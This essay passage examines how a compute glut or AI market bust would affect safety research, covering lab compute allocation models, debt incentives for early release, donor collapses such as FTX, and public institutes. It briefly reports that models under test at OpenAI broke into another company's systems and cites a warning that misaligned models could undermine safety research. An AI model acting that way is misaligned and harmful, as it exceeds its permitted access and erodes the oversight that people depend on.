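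Compute may be becoming a larger part of the cost of safety research as models take over more of the work, in which case a compute glut would help more. Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But it also warns that misaligned models could undermine that work and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. A lab that replaced safety researchers with cheap AI labor would still need some of those researchers to check the results.

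More compute also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model of a lab under regulation, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Tripling that share therefore raises the rate of learning by:

½ × (√3 − 1) ≈ 37%

Gan assumed these proportions and did not measure them. The model also does not include staff as a separate input, so it cannot represent a lab that triples its safety compute while laying off half the team.

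Long contracts limit the benefit too. According to Gan, Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. If demand fell, Anthropic's researchers could use the idle chips, but the company would still have to pay for them, which would leave less money for salaries. A lab that rents month by month would save cash immediately.

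The strongest reason to doubt that safety would gain is that capability experiments would become cheaper by the same amount. If a lab kept dividing its compute in the same proportions, its safety researchers would have more GPUs, but so would the researchers building the systems that need to be made safe.

Gan's model suggests when a regulator should change those proportions. It starts with 50% of a lab's compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. A regulator tries to reduce the chance of losing control of AI without reducing service to customers by more than a set amount. If customers could use all the compute that capability research will eventually free up, the best constant rule takes the extra safety compute from customers. If they couldn't use it, the best constant rule keeps customers at 45%, cuts capability research to 40.7% and raises safety to 14.3%.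 A lasting glut would resemble the second case, because customers would already have all the compute they wanted. But the lab in the model obeys the regulator and has no shareholders, and no existing law gives a regulator the power to set these shares.

### Would less money mean less racing?

Investors fund much of the competition between labs. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think this competition may be incompatible with safety. If investors withdrew, labs might train fewer large models and feel less pressure to match every release. The extra time could be useful even if safety budgets didn't grow.

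A cut in research compute would probably slow progress by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute reduces the pace by about 29%. In Gan's scenario, where the total stock of compute keeps growing, the most capable system then arrives after about 22 months instead of 18. If the stock didn't grow, which is closer to what would happen in a bust, the same cut would delay the system by 7.5 months.

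A credit squeeze would slow safety research most, because budgets would shrink while the price of renting compute stayed high. In a glut, that price might fall further than research budgets, and a lab's research might then not slow at all.

A struggling lab may release models sooner because it needs the revenue. If three more months of testing would delay $900 million in sales, a lab with $10 billion in cash can afford to wait, but one with $600 million may not survive.

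Debt makes this worse, because owners of a nearly bankrupt company keep the gains from a gamble while lenders bear most of the losses. Suppose a lab owes $5 billion. If it tests its new model fully, the company will certainly be worth $4 billion. If it releases the model now, there is a 40% chance that the company will be worth $8 billion and a 60% chance that an accident will leave it worth $1 billion. Early release is the worse choice for the company as a whole:

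0.40 × $8 billion + 0.60 × $1 billion = $3.8 billion

But the owners get nothing if they wait, because the company owes lenders more than it is worth. If the owners release early, they can expect 40% of the remaining $3 billion, or $1.2 billion. This calculation also leaves out any harm to people outside the company.

The richest labs are far from this position. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If its revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $6.6 billion a quarter, and its cash would last about five years. Its compute commitments, which are about six times its cash, could shorten that considerably.

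OpenAI showed in August 2026 that a well-funded lab can slow down. Constantin reports that it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did so after models under test broke into another company's systems and it could not rule out that a new model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. A lab with little cash would have found this much harder, especially in a glut, when it could earn little by renting out the idle chips.

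One lab's difficulties could also weaken safety commitments at others. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the revision, explains that Anthropic could always drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. Mowshowitz reads the new version as withdrawing a promise not to release potentially unsafe models (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). If a desperate rival cut its testing to release a model early, companies with conditional commitments would have grounds to relax theirs, even if they had plenty of money.

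A bust could leave fewer labs that might act recklessly, but the weakest would probably be most reckless just before they closed or found a buyer. Governments might also keep funding military or national AI programs for reasons unrelated to the stock market.

### Donors and public institutes

Much of the money for safety research outside companies comes from a few rich donors. A fall in share prices alone could reduce it, even if no data center defaulted and compute stayed expensive.

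The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 shows how suddenly a donor can disappear. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund said it might give away up to $1 billion in its first year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

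Some recipients had to return grant money. FTX's bankruptcy managers sought to recover grants for its creditors, and Effective Ventures, a charity that had received some, agreed to pay back $26.8 million. Bankman-Fried's fraud strengthened the managers' claims. A foundation that only lost money on its shares would make fewer new grants, but its recipients would normally keep earlier grants.

Open Philanthropy's experience in the same year is a closer parallel to a fall in AI shares. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by about 64% in 2022. That summer, Open Philanthropy cut a planned $500 million allocation to global health charities to $350 million, citing the fall in the markets. After FTX collapsed,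 while researchers who had lost its support were looking for another funder, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for work on long-term risks, including AI. It resumed them a few months later with a higher standard for grants.

A foundation that holds $10 billion in technology shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year spends $500 million. If the shares fell by 60%, giving 5% would come to $200 million, and continuing to give $500 million would take 12.5% of the remaining assets each year. A foundation with diversified investments or a cash reserve would have more time to adjust.

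Future donations depend even more directly on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. If safety groups expanded because they expected that money, a crash could reduce donations just as labs were making their own cuts.

Outside researchers with cash in hand would benefit from a glut, because compute would cost less and layoffs at labs would make experienced staff easier to hire.

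Government institutes can offset some of the losses because their budgets don't depend on share prices. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for outside alignment research. Congress provided up to $10 million for the equivalent American body in 2024. These sums are small compared with company spending. Britain's initial £100 million was worth about $125 million, roughly a third of the estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in a single quarter.

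Public institutes are well placed to test models and fund research that anyone can use, but they cannot replace a team inside a lab that changes how the lab trains its next model. The institutes also depend on companies for early access to models, which a lab rushing to release one may be less willing to give. A recession would also strain public budgets, though usually more slowly than a start-up's.

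### Spending that the law requires

A company in financial trouble would find it hardest to cut safety work required by law, such as risk assessments and incident reports. It could more easily cut voluntary work, such as long-term research, monitoring beyond what its published framework promises, and access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's plan to place independent evaluators inside the company is also voluntary.

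California requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab could therefore lawfully reduce its own requirements during a bust, although regulators and journalists would see the change.

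Airlines had legal safety duties throughout the years that Rose studied, and the less profitable ones still had more accidents. A legal minimum leaves room for choices about maintenance, training and experience. An AI company can likewise file every report on time while giving the teams that write them fewer staff and less compute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that transparency laws are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

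Voluntary agreements between companies and governments have not filled the gap. Gan notes that six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord did not specify how much compute they would give to safety research.

Insurers could in principle demand safety spending as a condition of cover, as they do in other industries. They would still want to prevent losses even when a lab's shareholders wanted cuts. But Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that covers only smaller losses has little reason to consider the largest risks.

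Some researchers want a legal or agreed minimum for safety. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a minimum share of compute, and a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. In a glut, a lab could cheaply meet a compute minimum by assigning idle GPUs to safety work while laying off the researchers who knew how to use them. A budget minimum would protect salaries better, but the required spending would shrink with the budget. If a lab's R&D budget fell from $3 billion to $1.2 billion, a one-third minimum would fall from $1 billion to $400 million.
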